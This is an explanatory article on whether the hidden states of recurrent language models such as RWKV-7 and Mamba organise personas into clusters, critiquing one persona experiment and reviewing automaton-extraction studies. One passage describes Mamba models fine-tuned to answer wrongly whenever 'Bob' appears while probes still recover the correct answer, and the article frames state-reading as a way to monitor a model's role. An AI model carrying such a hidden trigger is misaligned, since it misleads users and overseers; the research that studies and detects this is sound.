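# Whether the hidden state of a recurrent language model holds concepts and personas in organised clusters

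## What is the hidden state, and what would it mean for it to encode a persona?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes, at each point, how probable every possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. A recurrent language model processes the tokens in order and carries a fixed-size set of numbers, called the recurrent state or hidden state, from each one to the next. At every token, it updates these numbers and computes its prediction from them and the current token. Text on page one can affect what the model writes on page fifty only through this state.

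Transformers, the design behind most well-known language models, have no such state. They keep separate entries for every token so far, so their memory use grows with the text. This is a large part of why recurrent designs have come back since 2023. The main ones are RWKV, Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, along with hybrid models that mix recurrent layers with the attention layers of a transformer.

A recurrent model can be told to act as a nutritionist in one session and as a Linux terminal in another, and each instruction leaves behind a hidden state. Do instructions of the same kind leave similar states? Xiao (2026), in *DREAMSTATE*, plotted states from an RWKV-7 model in two dimensions and concluded that "high-level concepts and operational modes are encoded" in them. "Encoded" can mean several things, some much easier to show than others, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of what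 the state is.

### From one token to the next

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, built a small network that fed the values of its hidden units back in as extra input at the next step. One version, with 20 hidden units, learned to predict the next letter in a random sequence of the chunks "ba", "dii" and "guuu". Its error was high on the consonants, which were random, and low on the vowels. It also correctly predicted how many vowels followed each consonant. The second and third "u" of "guuu" are identical as inputs, but another "u" follows the second and a consonant follows the third, so the difference in prediction can only have come from the values carried over.

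The textbook form of the update, as Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, give it, is

$$h_t = g(W x_t + U h_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector for the current token, $h_{t-1}$ is the state after the previous token, $W$ and $U$ are weight matrices learned during training, and $g$ is a function such as the hyperbolic tangent, which maps every entry to a value between −1 and 1. The state starts at zero.

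This form has two drawbacks. It replaces the whole content of the state at every step, and because $g$ is non-linear, each step of training has to wait for the one before. Linear-recurrent models take $g$ out of the path from old state to new, which allows training to run in parallel across the text. They also make the state a matrix. In the notation of Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, with the differences between models gathered into one matrix $A_t$, the update and the readout are

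$$S_t = S_{t-1} A_t + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

For each token the layer computes a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$. The product $v_t k_t^\top$ is a matrix that files the value under the key, $A_t$ sets how much of the old content survives, and the query retrieves whatever sits under keys that resemble it. (Some papers, among them Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, write the transpose of all this, with $A_t$ on the left. The computation is the same.)

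The designs differ mostly in $A_t$, which all of them compute afresh from the current token:

- In Mamba, by Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, each row of the state has its own diagonal $A_t$, with entries that depend on a step size computed from the token, so the token sets how fast old content fades.
- In Gated DeltaNet, $A_t = \alpha_t(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$, which shrinks everything by the factor $\alpha_t$ and also removes part of what sits under the current key (the new value then goes in with weight $\beta_t$).
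- In RWKV-7, by Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, $A_t = \mathrm{diag}(w_t) - \hat\kappa_t (a_t \odot \hat\kappa_t)^\top$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so every key channel has its own fading rate $w_t$ and its own removal strength $a_t$, and the key for removing, $\hat\kappa_t$, can differ from the key for writing.

A state of two rows and two columns is small enough to update by hand. Let the first token have key $(1,0)$ and value $(2,1)$. The state was zero, so it becomes

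$$S_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let the second token have key $(0,1)$ and value $(0,3)$, and let $A_2$ halve everything, as a model with plain fading might do. Then

$$S_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The query $(1,0)$ now returns the first column, $(1, 0.5)$, which is half the first token's value. The query $(0,1)$ returns $(0,3)$.

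If the second token had used the same key as the first, the query $(1,0)$ would return $(1, 3.5)$ under plain fading, a blend that matches neither token. Under the Gated DeltaNet rule with $\alpha_2 = \beta_2 = 1$, the old value would be erased before the new one was written, and the query would return $(0,3)$. Real keys are rarely identical or perfectly distinct, so a real state contains many partial blends and partial overwrites. Its entries are unlabelled, and none is reserved for the model's persona.

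### How large a real state is

Xiao used the smallest RWKV-7 model, which is called 0.1B and has about 191 million weights. It has 12 layers, and each layer runs 12 parallel copies of the mechanism, called heads. Each head's state is a 64 by 64 matrix, so one layer carries 12 × 64 × 64 = 49,152 numbers and the whole model carries 589,824. The model also passes on 18,432 numbers that hold vectors from the previous token only, but it replaces these at every step, so any information that lasts longer has to be stored in the matrices.

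Researchers flatten the matrices in a layer's state into one list of 49,152 numbers. Each prompt then becomes a point in a space with that many dimensions, and researchers can check which points lie close together.

Despite its size, the state is a lossy summary. Yang and colleagues explain that a head can keep only as many keys fully separate as its keys have dimensions (64 in this model), and beyond that the stored values interfere with each other. Peng and colleagues tested a two-layer RWKV-7 with 8,192 numbers in its state. It recalled about 73% of 256 key-value pairs from a sequence of 2,048 tokens, which they convert to roughly half a bit of information per number. Picking one role out of a thousand takes only about ten bits, so limited capacity is unlikely to stop a state from holding a persona. The open question is how the state holds one, if it does.

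### The cache and the residual stream

A transformer's counterpart to the state is its cache of keys and values. Gu and Dao say that attention does not compress the context at all, since the cache stores everything. A transformer of the same shape as RWKV-7 0.1B, with ordinary attention, would add 18,432 numbers to its cache for each token (a key and a value of 768 entries each in each of 12 layers). The cache would be as large as the RWKV-7 state after 32 tokens and 128 times as large after 4,096 tokens, the length Peng and colleagues trained on.

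Entries in a transformer's cache never change once written, so the entries for a persona prompt stay at known positions for the rest of the conversation. A recurrent model instead updates a single state at every token. Information from the prompt may have faded or blended with other information a thousand tokens later, so a measurement taken right after the prompt does not establish what the state holds later.

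The residual stream is different from the state, though people often confuse the two. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the term for the running sum, at one token position, of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from that sum and adds its output to it. RWKV and Mamba have a residual stream too; in RWKV-7 0.1B it is 768 numbers wide. The model builds the residual stream layer by layer at each token, whereas each layer carries its own state forward from one token to the next. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, describe the residual stream as local to the token and the state as a compression of everything before that token.

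The two affect each other, because the layer computes its keys, values and $A_t$ from the residual stream, and the readout $o_t$ goes back into the stream after further processing. A persona could therefore show up in both, in only one, or in each at different times, and a result about one is at best indirect evidence about the other.

Many papers use "hidden state" to mean the residual stream. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) distinguishes the recurrent state from the residual stream when describing how Mamba and RWKV were steered, but calls the residual stream the hidden state in a later section. A claim about a model's "hidden state" may mean either, so it helps to check which one was measured.

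NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning is a hybrid model that combines Mamba-2 layers with attention layers, so it has both a recurrent state and a growing cache. Wang and Reid read its state and residual stream but not its cache, so they treat their readings as incomplete.

### Topic, persona and operating mode

A topic is what a text is about. A persona is the character or expert the model is prompted to act as. An operating mode is a way the model is prompted to respond, such as by imitating a terminal, telling a story or translating.

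These can vary independently. With databases as the topic, one prompt might ask the model to behave as a database terminal and return only query results, another to be a patient teacher who explains how tables join, and another to write a poem about an unused index. The topic is constant and the other two change. The persona of a patient teacher could also stay the same while the topic changes from databases to the French Revolution.

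Persona prompts tend to set the role, format and subject together. "Act as a Linux terminal" names a role, requires a very particular format and makes computing the subject. If the states from several terminal prompts lie close together, the reason could be the role, the format, the subject or simply the words that the prompts share.

A second ambiguity matters more for monitoring a model. The hidden state can encode the fact that the prompt *asked for* a nutritionist, and it can also encode whatever makes the model *respond as* one. Only the second is a role the model has taken on. One can be present without the other, for instance when a model ignores its instructions or drifts away from them.

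### Four meanings of "encodes"

Someone who writes that the state encodes personas might mean any of these:

- Personas are decodable: a classifier trained on some states can predict the persona for new ones.
- Personas are linearly separable: flat boundaries can divide the states by persona without error.
- Personas are clustered: states lie closer to others of the same persona than to the rest, so that a procedure with no access to the labels could find the groups.
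- Personas are causally used: changing the persona in the state changes the model's output in the matching way.

One of these can hold even when a seemingly weaker one does not, as a few points on squared paper are enough to show.

If group A has points at (0,0), (4,0), (8,0) and (12,0), and group B has points directly above them at (0,1), (4,1), (8,1) and (12,1), a horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the groups perfectly. But each point's nearest neighbour is in the other group, 1 unit away, while the nearest member of its own group is 4 units away. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, averages about −0.2. A procedure that looked for two compact groups without labels would split the points into left and right halves, each containing two points from A and two from B.

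Real states could easily look like this. The long direction might be topic or prompt length, and the short one a small, consistent shift that the persona adds. Anyone with labels could easily decode the persona, but no clusters would appear.

In a space this large, perfect separation of the states at hand is close to worthless as evidence. A straight line can split any three points in a plane, however they are labelled, unless all three lie on one line. Likewise, a flat boundary can split up to 49,153 points in 49,152 dimensions, however they are labelled, unless they line up in some special way. With 200 prompts, such a boundary therefore exists for *any* division into two groups, including one made by tossing coins. This is why the definition of "decodable" requires new states.

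Classes can also be decodable without being linearly separable. For example, small clouds of points might sit at the four corners of a square, with diagonally opposite corners sharing a label. A classifier that can draw curved boundaries will label new points correctly, but no single straight line can separate the two labels.

Clustering in the hidden state does not show that the model uses the clusters. Let group A be (0,1), (0,2) and (0,3), and group B be (10,1), (10,2) and (10,3). The groups are well separated, with a silhouette score of 0.87. Now suppose the model's output depends only on the second coordinate. Changing a point's first coordinate from 0 to 10 moves it from A to B but does not change the output. Similarly, in the worked example above, the query $(0,1)$ returned the second column of the state, so the contents of the first column made no difference. A later token might produce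 a different query, so "not used" means only that the model did not use the information for the outputs tested.

A difference between groups can also directly affect the output when the groups are not clustered. In the two-row picture, this is true of A and B if the output depends on height.

A classifier can decode the correct answer from a recurrent language model's activations even when the model gives a false one. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Mamba to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correctly when "Alice" did. Classifiers trained only on Alice prompts still recovered the correct answer from the model's activations on Bob prompts. These classifiers were applied to the residual stream, so the result is not about the hidden state. It also doesn't prove that the model made no use of the correct answer, since a model that gets things wrong in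 a systematic way might compute the right answer on the way to the wrong one.

Ordinary distance between states is only a rough guide to how differently the model will behave. RWKV-7 normalises what each head returns, and Peng and colleagues explain that this keeps the numerical size of the state from affecting how the model can use it. Doubling every number in one head's state therefore moves the flattened point a long way but leaves the head's normalised readout practically the same.

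Nobody can view 49,152 dimensions directly, so most published pictures of states use one of two methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the points linearly onto the few directions in which they vary most. t-SNE is a non-linear method that places the points on a page so that near neighbours stay near. Such pictures always keep only a small part of the information about the original distances.

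### Why it matters

In a purely recurrent model, earlier text can affect the output only through the hidden state, which has a known and constant size. If people could read that state, they could check what role a model had taken on after a long conversation without rereading the conversation or searching a growing cache. Hybrid models complicate this, but some of them are large and recent, which is a practical reason to learn to read hidden states.

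Each of the four meanings would support a different kind of check. Decodability is enough to detect roles that somebody has listed in advance and collected examples of. Clusters could also reveal roles that nobody had thought to list, which are probably the ones someone monitoring the model would most want to know about. Both checks depend on how closely the state is linked to behaviour. If the part of the state that encodes "nutritionist" merely records the prompt, a check will still detect that role after the model has started to act as something else.

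## What did the RWKV-7 persona experiment do and find?

Xiao makes the most direct claim that a recurrent state organises personas. In the first part of *DREAMSTATE*, Xiao gave persona prompts to a pretrained RWKV-7 0.1B, plotted the resulting states, and then trained a second model to generate such states. The rest of the paper proposes a new architecture in which a network adjusts some of RWKV's weights to suit the text. The main result reported for this architecture is a steadily falling training loss, which does not show how states are organised.

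### The plot

Xiao ran the model on each prompt, saved the final state, and plotted all the states using t-SNE. The states formed "distinct clusters" that matched the persona categories. For example, the states for programmers and system administrators were close together, and apart from those for storytellers and poets. Xiao calls this "crucial evidence" that the state has a meaningful structure.

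This is a claim that personas are clustered, and it rests on looking at a picture. One thing in its favour is that t-SNE has no access to labels, so the groups cannot come from fitting a boundary to them. (The method can still distort distances, and even show groups that are not there.)

Xiao took each state at the end of the instruction, before the model had written anything, so the plot doesn't show whether the model would play the role.

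### The prompts

The appendix lists 23 of the prompts in four categories.

| Category | Roles | Wording that recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Code and logic (7) | Linux terminal, Ethereum developer, JavaScript console, SQL terminal, cyber security specialist, regex generator, mathematician | "I will type … and you will reply" in four (one has "respond") |
| Creative writing (5) | storyteller, novelist, poet, screenwriter, movie critic | "engaging" or "engage" in four |
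| Planning and advisory (6) | dietitian, travel guide, personal trainer, career counselor, advertiser, financial analyst | "I will provide you with" in two |
| Language and explanation (5) | English translator, philosophy teacher, historian, etymologist, journalist | "research" in three |

At least two of them, the Linux terminal and the English translator, match entries in *Awesome ChatGPT Prompts* almost word for word. The developer Fatih Kadir Akın started this public list after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, according to prompts.chat's *The History of Awesome ChatGPT Prompts*. The Linux entry ends with a first command for the terminal to run. The version in Xiao's appendix omits this command, so the model has a role but no task yet.

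Twenty of the 23 prompts open with "I want you to act as". The mathematician prompt has "act like", and the Ethereum one begins "Imagine you are". The dietitian prompt is barely a persona prompt. It starts "As a dietitian, I would like to design a vegetarian recipe", so the user is the dietitian and simply asks the model for a suggestion.

Nearly every prompt opens the same way, so the opening cannot explain why the states fall into different groups, but the wording after it might. The JavaScript prompt is 24 words long, and 20 of them appear in the same order in the Linux prompt; the only difference is the name of the device. The screenwriter and movie critic prompts both continue "You will develop an engaging and creative", followed by "script" and "movie review" respectively. A critic's work is arguably closer to a journalist's than to a novelist's, but the critic's prompt is worded like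 the screenwriter's, and the appendix groups it with the creative writers.

One pair of prompts, however, may support Xiao's reading. The cyber security and philosophy prompts share a template, in which the user "will provide some" information or topics, "and it will be your job to" do something with them, but the appendix puts them in different categories. If their states also fell into different groups, subject matter mattered more than the template in this case. The paper does not discuss where either prompt fell.

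The categories also mix topic with operating mode. The cyber security specialist gives advice, which would suit the advisory group, but its topic is computing. The translator transforms its input, much as a terminal does, yet it is grouped with the philosophy teacher. So even if the clusters matched the categories perfectly, it would be unclear what the states were grouped by.

It is also unclear whether Xiao chose the categories before or after seeing the plot. The appendix describes them as categories that "align with the semantic clusters observed" in the plot. The match between categories and clusters is a finding if Xiao chose the categories beforehand, but some match was guaranteed if Xiao named the groups after seeing the plot, because people can find a theme in almost any handful of prompts.

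### Generating a state from a description

Next, Xiao trained a diffusion model on states. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and can then produce new examples by starting from pure noise. Most people know the method from image generators. Here the data are RWKV-7 states:

1. Run RWKV-7 over a large text corpus and store each text with the final state it leaves. The method uses the state of a single layer, flattened into one list of numbers, $s$.
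2. Turn each text into an embedding $c$, a vector that represents the text.
3. Draw random noise $\epsilon$ and mix it with the state. The proportions depend on a noise level $t$ (which has nothing to do with the position of a token).
4. Train a network $\epsilon_\phi$ to work out from the mixture, the noise level and the embedding what the noise was.
5. To generate a state, start with pure noise and remove the predicted noise bit by bit, using the embedding of the prompt whose state is wanted.
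6. Give RWKV-7 the result as its starting state and let it write.

Training minimises the average of

$$\left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\phi\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, s + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\; t,\; c\right) \right\|^2$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 (almost all state) to near 0 (almost all noise). Suppose that $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$, that one entry of the state is 2 and that the noise for that entry is 1. The network receives $0.8 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 1 = 2.2$. If it correctly predicts that the noise was 1, subtracting $0.6$ and dividing by $0.8$ gives back the 2.

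A diffusion model can easily learn to generate points from a single round cloud with no groups in it, so its success here does not show that the hidden states form clusters. Xiao nevertheless takes that success as confirmation that the state is structured. Xiao also gives no measure of how closely the generated states resemble real ones, so the only evidence for this part is what RWKV-7 wrote when it started from those generated states.

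The generator produces the state of one layer, but RWKV-7 0.1B needs a state for all twelve. The paper does not specify which layer Xiao trained the generator on, or what states the other eleven layers held when the model started writing. If those states were left by a storyteller prompt, they could have produced the persona without the generated state.

### The three sample outputs

Xiao prompted RWKV-7 to act as a storyteller and produce a story on perseverance, and compared three starting states. The paper prints one output for each:

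- **A real state left by generic text.** The model asks for an example, then gives tips such as speaking "in a way that's natural for children and adults". Xiao's verdict is that it comments on storytelling when it should be telling a story.
- **A state generated from the storyteller prompt.** The model writes about "how to create fun ideas", recommends sentence frames and proposes a game with music. Xiao's verdict is that it adopts the persona but misses the theme.
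- **An interpolated state**, meant to combine "I need an interesting story on perseverance" with "A story about a desert facing climate change". The model asks for examples, then offers one of an engaging story, which begins "If you look at the desert as a painting". Xiao counts this as a success and reads the desert as a metaphor for perseverance.

The first verdict is fair, but the second is hard to accept because the output is advice about having ideas, with no story or narrator. The generic state's tips on engaging an audience are, if anything, closer to a storyteller's concerns.

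The third output is the most interesting, though perhaps not for the reason Xiao gives. It contains little about perseverance, but it mentions a desert that has "changed over time", which fits the climate-change prompt. Nothing in the task, as Xiao describes it, mentioned deserts, so the topic most likely passed from the second prompt into the generated state, and from there into the text. This is the closest the paper comes to showing that something in the state affects the output. But only a topic appears to have carried over, and the evidence is a single sample. Xiao does not report how many outputs the model produced or how these three were chosen.

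It is also doubtful that the desert shows two ideas blending. Xiao made the hybrid by interpolating between the starting noise of the two generated states. In a diffusion model like this one, information about the prompt enters through the embedding and the starting noise is normally random, so mixing the noise would not mix perseverance with deserts. Xiao may have mixed the embeddings too, or recovered the noise by running the process backwards from each state, but the paper mentions neither. If the desert prompt's embedding guided the whole process, we would expect a desert even without blending. The comparison does not include a state generated from the desert prompt alone, which would have settled this.

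The comparison also leaves out the real state produced by the storyteller prompt, so it does not show whether the generated state works better or worse than the real one. Because the baseline came from generic text, the first two outputs differ both in whether the state was real and in what it was about.

A different output is weak evidence in any case, because this model is very sensitive to its starting state. Peng and colleagues tested RWKV-7 0.1B on 142 passages from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. In these passages, the last word was also the first word and appeared nowhere in between. The model got 9.2% of them right, but 36.6% when one end-of-text marker was placed in front of the passage. The marker contains no information about the passage, so a change in the starting state can greatly change the model's behaviour without involving a persona.

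The model's small size makes any test of this kind difficult. It scored 25.4% on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, where guessing gets 25%. A model this weak might fail to write a decent story even if its state represented a storyteller perfectly. The incoherent outputs are therefore not much evidence against organised states either.

Xiao also reports that structuring the initial noise could make the resulting text more repetitive or more chaotic, but gives no examples or measurements.

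### What the paper leaves out

Several details that a reader would need in order to judge the plot are missing:

- **The number of points.** Xiao calls the 23 prompts "a selection", so the plot may contain more.
- **The layer.** The method section settles on a single layer without naming it, and the plot could show that layer, another one or all twelve.
- **The t-SNE settings.** These include the perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that the method tries to keep close to each point.
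- **A clustering score.** A silhouette score computed on the full states would show whether the groups exist outside the picture.
- **An untrained baseline.** This would be the same plot from an RWKV-7 with random weights, to show how much of the grouping the model had to learn.
- **A text-only baseline.** This would be the same plot made from the prompts themselves, for example from counts of their words.
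- **Other models.** All the plotted states come from one model.

The appendix refers readers to the released code for more details of the prompts, so the number of points and the settings may be recorded there. Xiao's preprint has only one listed version, dated 27 January 2026. As of June 2026, the paper's Hugging Face page showed no linked models, datasets or demos.

Most of these gaps would be easy to fill. RWKV-7 0.1B is small enough to run on a laptop, and the appendix has enough prompts for a first attempt.

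### Two readings of the result

If Xiao chose the categories in advance and the groups are as clear in the full space as on the page, then a very small model that nobody trained to sort personas ends up in similar states after prompts that people would also consider similar. It does so even though almost all the prompts start with the same six words, and even when prompts in different categories share a template, as with the cyber security specialist and the philosophy teacher. The desert output would also suggest that later text can draw on the content of such a state. The state would then hold a usable summary of the kind of prompt the model has just read, which would be a real finding for a model of this size but would not show that the model had taken on a persona.

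On the least favourable reading, the plot shows only that similar texts produce similar states. The terminal prompts would lie together because they are nearly the same sentence, and the creative prompts because they repeat "engaging" and "captivating". Xiao named the groups after seeing them. On this reading, the desert was either luck or came from a text embedding that contained the word.

The paper doesn't rule out this second reading, and the overlap in wording makes much of it plausible. The experiment is a good reason to look for organised persona states but weak evidence that they exist.

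## Do clusters form in recurrent states when the right grouping is known?

Xiao's persona categories are a poor standard for judging clusters, since people could reasonably sort the same 23 prompts in other ways. The right grouping is clearer when researchers train a small recurrent network on an artificial language whose rules they wrote. They can work out which inputs should have the same effect on the network, then check whether its hidden states group accordingly.

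### Nouns and verbs in Elman's network

Elman also trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in 10,000 very short sentences, such as "woman smash plate", which a program generated from 29 words. Each word entered the network as a vector with a 1 in that word's own position and 0s everywhere else, so the vector for "woman" was no closer to the vector for "man" than to the vector for "smash".

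After training, Elman recorded the hidden state at each of the roughly 27,000 words in the stream, averaged the states for each of the 29 distinct words, and applied hierarchical clustering to the averages. This method builds a tree by joining the closest points first and then ever larger groups. The two main branches were nouns and verbs. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and the animate nouns into humans and animals. The verbs divided by whether they took a direct object.

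Averaging could have produced some of this clustering, as Elman acknowledges in a footnote that credits Tony Plate. The hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words, and the verbs in these sentences all follow nouns. If you average the states for two verbs over many sentences, the averages will be similar even in a network that has learned nothing. Elman therefore clustered all the individual states as well. The tree was the same, and no occurrence of a word appeared on another word's branch. Averaging therefore doesn't explain the tree, but words of one class still share their typical contexts, and only a comparison with an untrained network could show how much of the tree those contexts produce without learning.

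In another experiment, Elman replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran the network again without further training. "Zog" took the same place in the tree that "man" had held. Training had never adjusted the weights for this input, so its position must have come from the preceding words. Similar preceding words can therefore produce similar hidden states even when the network has learned nothing about the latest input.

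The groups were also nested. States for "boy" at the start of a sentence lay together, as did those for "boy" at the end, and "girl" showed the same pattern. The same states can thus be clustered by word class, word or position, depending on the level of the tree.

### Reading a machine off the clusters

A finite automaton defines the right grouping more exactly than word classes do. It has a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. For example, an automaton that recognises strings of 0s and 1s with no three 0s in a row needs four states: the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, or it already contains three 0s in a row.

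The strings "1" and "001011" look different, but they put this automaton in the same state because any continuation allowed after one is allowed after the other. The right grouping depends only on what can follow a string, so looking for it in the hidden states is a much harder test than checking whether similar texts produce similar states.

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained an Elman network on strings from a known finite-state grammar, which it could learn to recognise perfectly. Their cluster analyses showed that the network's hidden states encoded information about the entire path through the grammar, as far as it mattered for prediction. Hidden states can therefore differ between paths that lead to the same point in the grammar.

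Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to recover the automaton itself. They plotted the states of a four-unit network trained on the "no three 0s" language, saw clusters, and hypothesised that each cluster, or collection of clusters, was an automaton state. Their procedure turns this into a machine:

1. Divide the range of each unit into $q$ equal intervals, which cuts the space of hidden states into boxes.
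2. Start from the network's initial state and feed it each possible symbol.
3. If the network lands in a new box, add a state to the automaton. If it lands in a box it has visited before, only add an arrow to that state.
4. Continue until no new boxes turn up, then merge any automaton states that behave identically.

Omlin and Giles trained eight-unit networks on 1,000 strings from a random ten-state automaton and tested them on random strings of 1,000 symbols. The networks misclassified 4.6% of the test strings on average. They then compared automata extracted from the networks, and the smallest ones that fitted the training data misclassified only 0.02%. Omlin and Giles attribute the networks' errors to internal states that become unstable over long strings. An extracted automaton avoids this because it is always in exactly one of its states.

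The result depended on $q$, though. Omlin and Giles extracted three different automata from a single network by setting $q$ to 3, 6 and 8. All three classified every training string correctly, but only the one with $q = 3$ matched the machine that had generated the strings. Omlin and Giles could at least discard automata that contradicted the training labels, but someone searching for unlisted personas has no labels to check against.

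Kolen's *Fool's Gold* had already raised two objections to this kind of extraction in 1993. The first is that nearby states need not behave alike. By the standard definition, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs, and being close at one moment does not guarantee that. Kolen started a three-unit network from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventeenth step, some were giving one output and some the other. By the fiftieth, they had spread across the whole region the network could reach.

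Two states in the same cluster can receive the same symbol and move to different clusters. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) describes the usual remedy of keeping only the more frequent transition. This makes the automaton deterministic, but it also hides the evidence that the cluster was not a single state.

Modern linear-recurrent models are partly protected from this. If two states in one layer of Mamba or Gated DeltaNet receive the same keys, values and $A_t$, the difference between them is multiplied by $A_t$ at each step. Since $A_t$ only fades or removes content in these models, the difference cannot grow. It can still grow in the model as a whole, because each layer's readout affects the inputs of the layers above, and because the text the model generates becomes part of its input.

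Kolen's other objection is that the way an observer divides the space can create the structure. For example, an observer might note at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the left or the right. The notes from wheels of many speeds form a language with matching runs of "left" and "right", which a context-free grammar can describe. If the observer divides the same wheels into three regions, the notes form a language that no context-free grammar can describe. For persona states, the equivalent choice is how many clusters to look for.

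### A direct test on 1,350 networks

Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested what they call the clustering hypothesis, the assumption that hidden states with similar meanings form clusters. They used 59 languages with known automata of up to 12 states. Most were random, and five came from earlier work, including a model of a messaging-protocol server. For each language, they trained two copies each of four network types in three sizes, or 24 networks. They kept the 1,350 of 1,416 networks that classified at least 80% of test strings correctly.

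They then ran each network and its automaton on the same 2,000 strings and recorded both states at every symbol. This gave about 10,000 distinct hidden states per network, each labelled with the correct automaton state.

To score a clustering, they measured how mixed the labels in each cluster were. If $Q$ is the set of automaton states and $p_{q,k}$ is the share of cluster $k$ that has label $q$, the cluster's ambiguity is

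$$\mathrm{amb}(k) = -\sum_{q \in Q} p_{q,k} \log_{|Q|} p_{q,k}$$

A cluster's ambiguity is the entropy of its labels, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the automaton has four states, a cluster with only one label scores 0, a cluster split evenly between two labels scores 0.5, and one split evenly among all four scores 1. The weighted ambiguity of a whole clustering is the average over its clusters, weighted by size, and a clustering is perfect if it scores 0. For example, if 300 hidden states are in a pure cluster and 100 are in one that scores 0.5, the weighted ambiguity is 0.125.

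The main methods were logistic regression, k-means and mean shift. Logistic regression learns flat boundaries from the labels, while the other two don't use the labels. K-means divides the points into a chosen number of groups around central points. Mean shift finds dense regions, and its bandwidth setting determines how fine-grained they are. In the results below, $n$ is the number of states in the automaton.

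| Method | Average number of groups | Perfect results (of 1,350) | Mean weighted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (uses labels) | 8 | 1,235 (91%) | 0.004 |
| k-means with $n$ clusters | 8.5 | 49 (4%) | 0.395 |
| k-means with $2n$ clusters | 16 | 209 (15%) | 0.200 |
| k-means with $4n$ clusters | 33 | 432 (32%) | 0.068 |
| k-means with $8n$ clusters | 67 | 783 (58%) | 0.018 |
| Mean shift, one-eighth bandwidth | 391 | 1,331 (99%) | 0.005 |

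The logistic regression result means that the hidden states are linearly separable by automaton state in 91% of the networks. Muškardin and colleagues fitted and scored the boundaries on the same states, but the separation is real because these networks have about 10,000 points in at most a few hundred dimensions, and flat boundaries could not separate that many points under an arbitrary grouping. The same test would prove little for 200 prompts in 49,152 dimensions.

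With as many clusters as the automaton has states, k-means got a perfect result in only 4% of networks. So the groups found without labels are mostly not the automaton's states.

Each cluster usually covers only part of an automaton state. Muškardin and colleagues describe how to set a network's weights by hand so that it imitates an automaton exactly, and this network forms a cluster for every combination of automaton state and latest symbol. A network imitating a four-state automaton with two symbols would thus have up to eight clusters. Trained networks seem to do something similar, because k-means does far better when it can divide each automaton state into several clusters. The researchers also built automata from the clusters in networks with perfect clusterings. These automata were larger than necessary but could be reduced to the correct one.

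However, allowing more clusters makes the test easier. If every hidden state had its own cluster, the ambiguity would be 0 for any labels. The mean-shift result comes close to this. The researchers ran that method on only about 2,500 hidden states per network, and in the most extreme case it found 1,448 clusters, with fewer than two states in each on average. They acknowledge that such clusterings "hardly group states in many cases", which makes high accuracy trivial. At its default bandwidth, the same method found an average of 1.35 clusters and nearly maximal ambiguity. Kolen's worry about the observer's choices is hard to dismiss when the results depend this much on the bandwidth.

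K-means with $8n$ clusters is a fairer test, since 67 clusters for 10,000 hidden states leaves about 150 in each. The worst network still scored 0.67. For a ten-state automaton, this is about as mixed as if every cluster were split evenly among nearly five automaton states. That network still classified at least 80% of strings correctly, so a recurrent network can do its task fairly well without clusters that k-means can find. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on the clustering hypothesis alone in safety-critical uses such as autonomous driving.

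Clusters became cleaner as networks learned. In the plotted training runs, ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations of −0.87 for an Elman network, −0.96 for an LSTM and −0.90 for a GRU. (LSTMs and GRUs have gates that control what the network keeps.) Because these correlations were measured over the course of training, they do not show that more accurate networks have cleaner clusters in general, but they do suggest that the clusters are largely a product of learning the language.

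The clusters also varied with the type of network. GRUs had the cleanest ones, and Elman networks that used ReLU, a function with no upper limit, had the most ambiguous. Muškardin and colleagues suggest that the hyperbolic tangent may help because values can bunch together near its limits. Linear-recurrent models have no such function between the old state and the new one, so if this explanation is right, their clusters may well be looser. The study did not include any of these models.

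### Tasks in a pretrained Mamba

*State Soup* (Pióro, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a known-answer test on a large linear-recurrent model. The researchers gave Mamba-2.8b, a 64-layer model with 2.8 billion parameters, lists of examples of simple tasks, such as pairing countries with their capitals, English words with their French translations, or singular nouns with their plurals. The right grouping is known because the researchers chose the task for each list.

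For each task, they made 12 non-overlapping lists of 16 examples and saved the hidden state after each list. They plotted the layer 32 states with t-SNE, choosing that layer because middle layers encoded the task most reliably. States from the same task grouped together.

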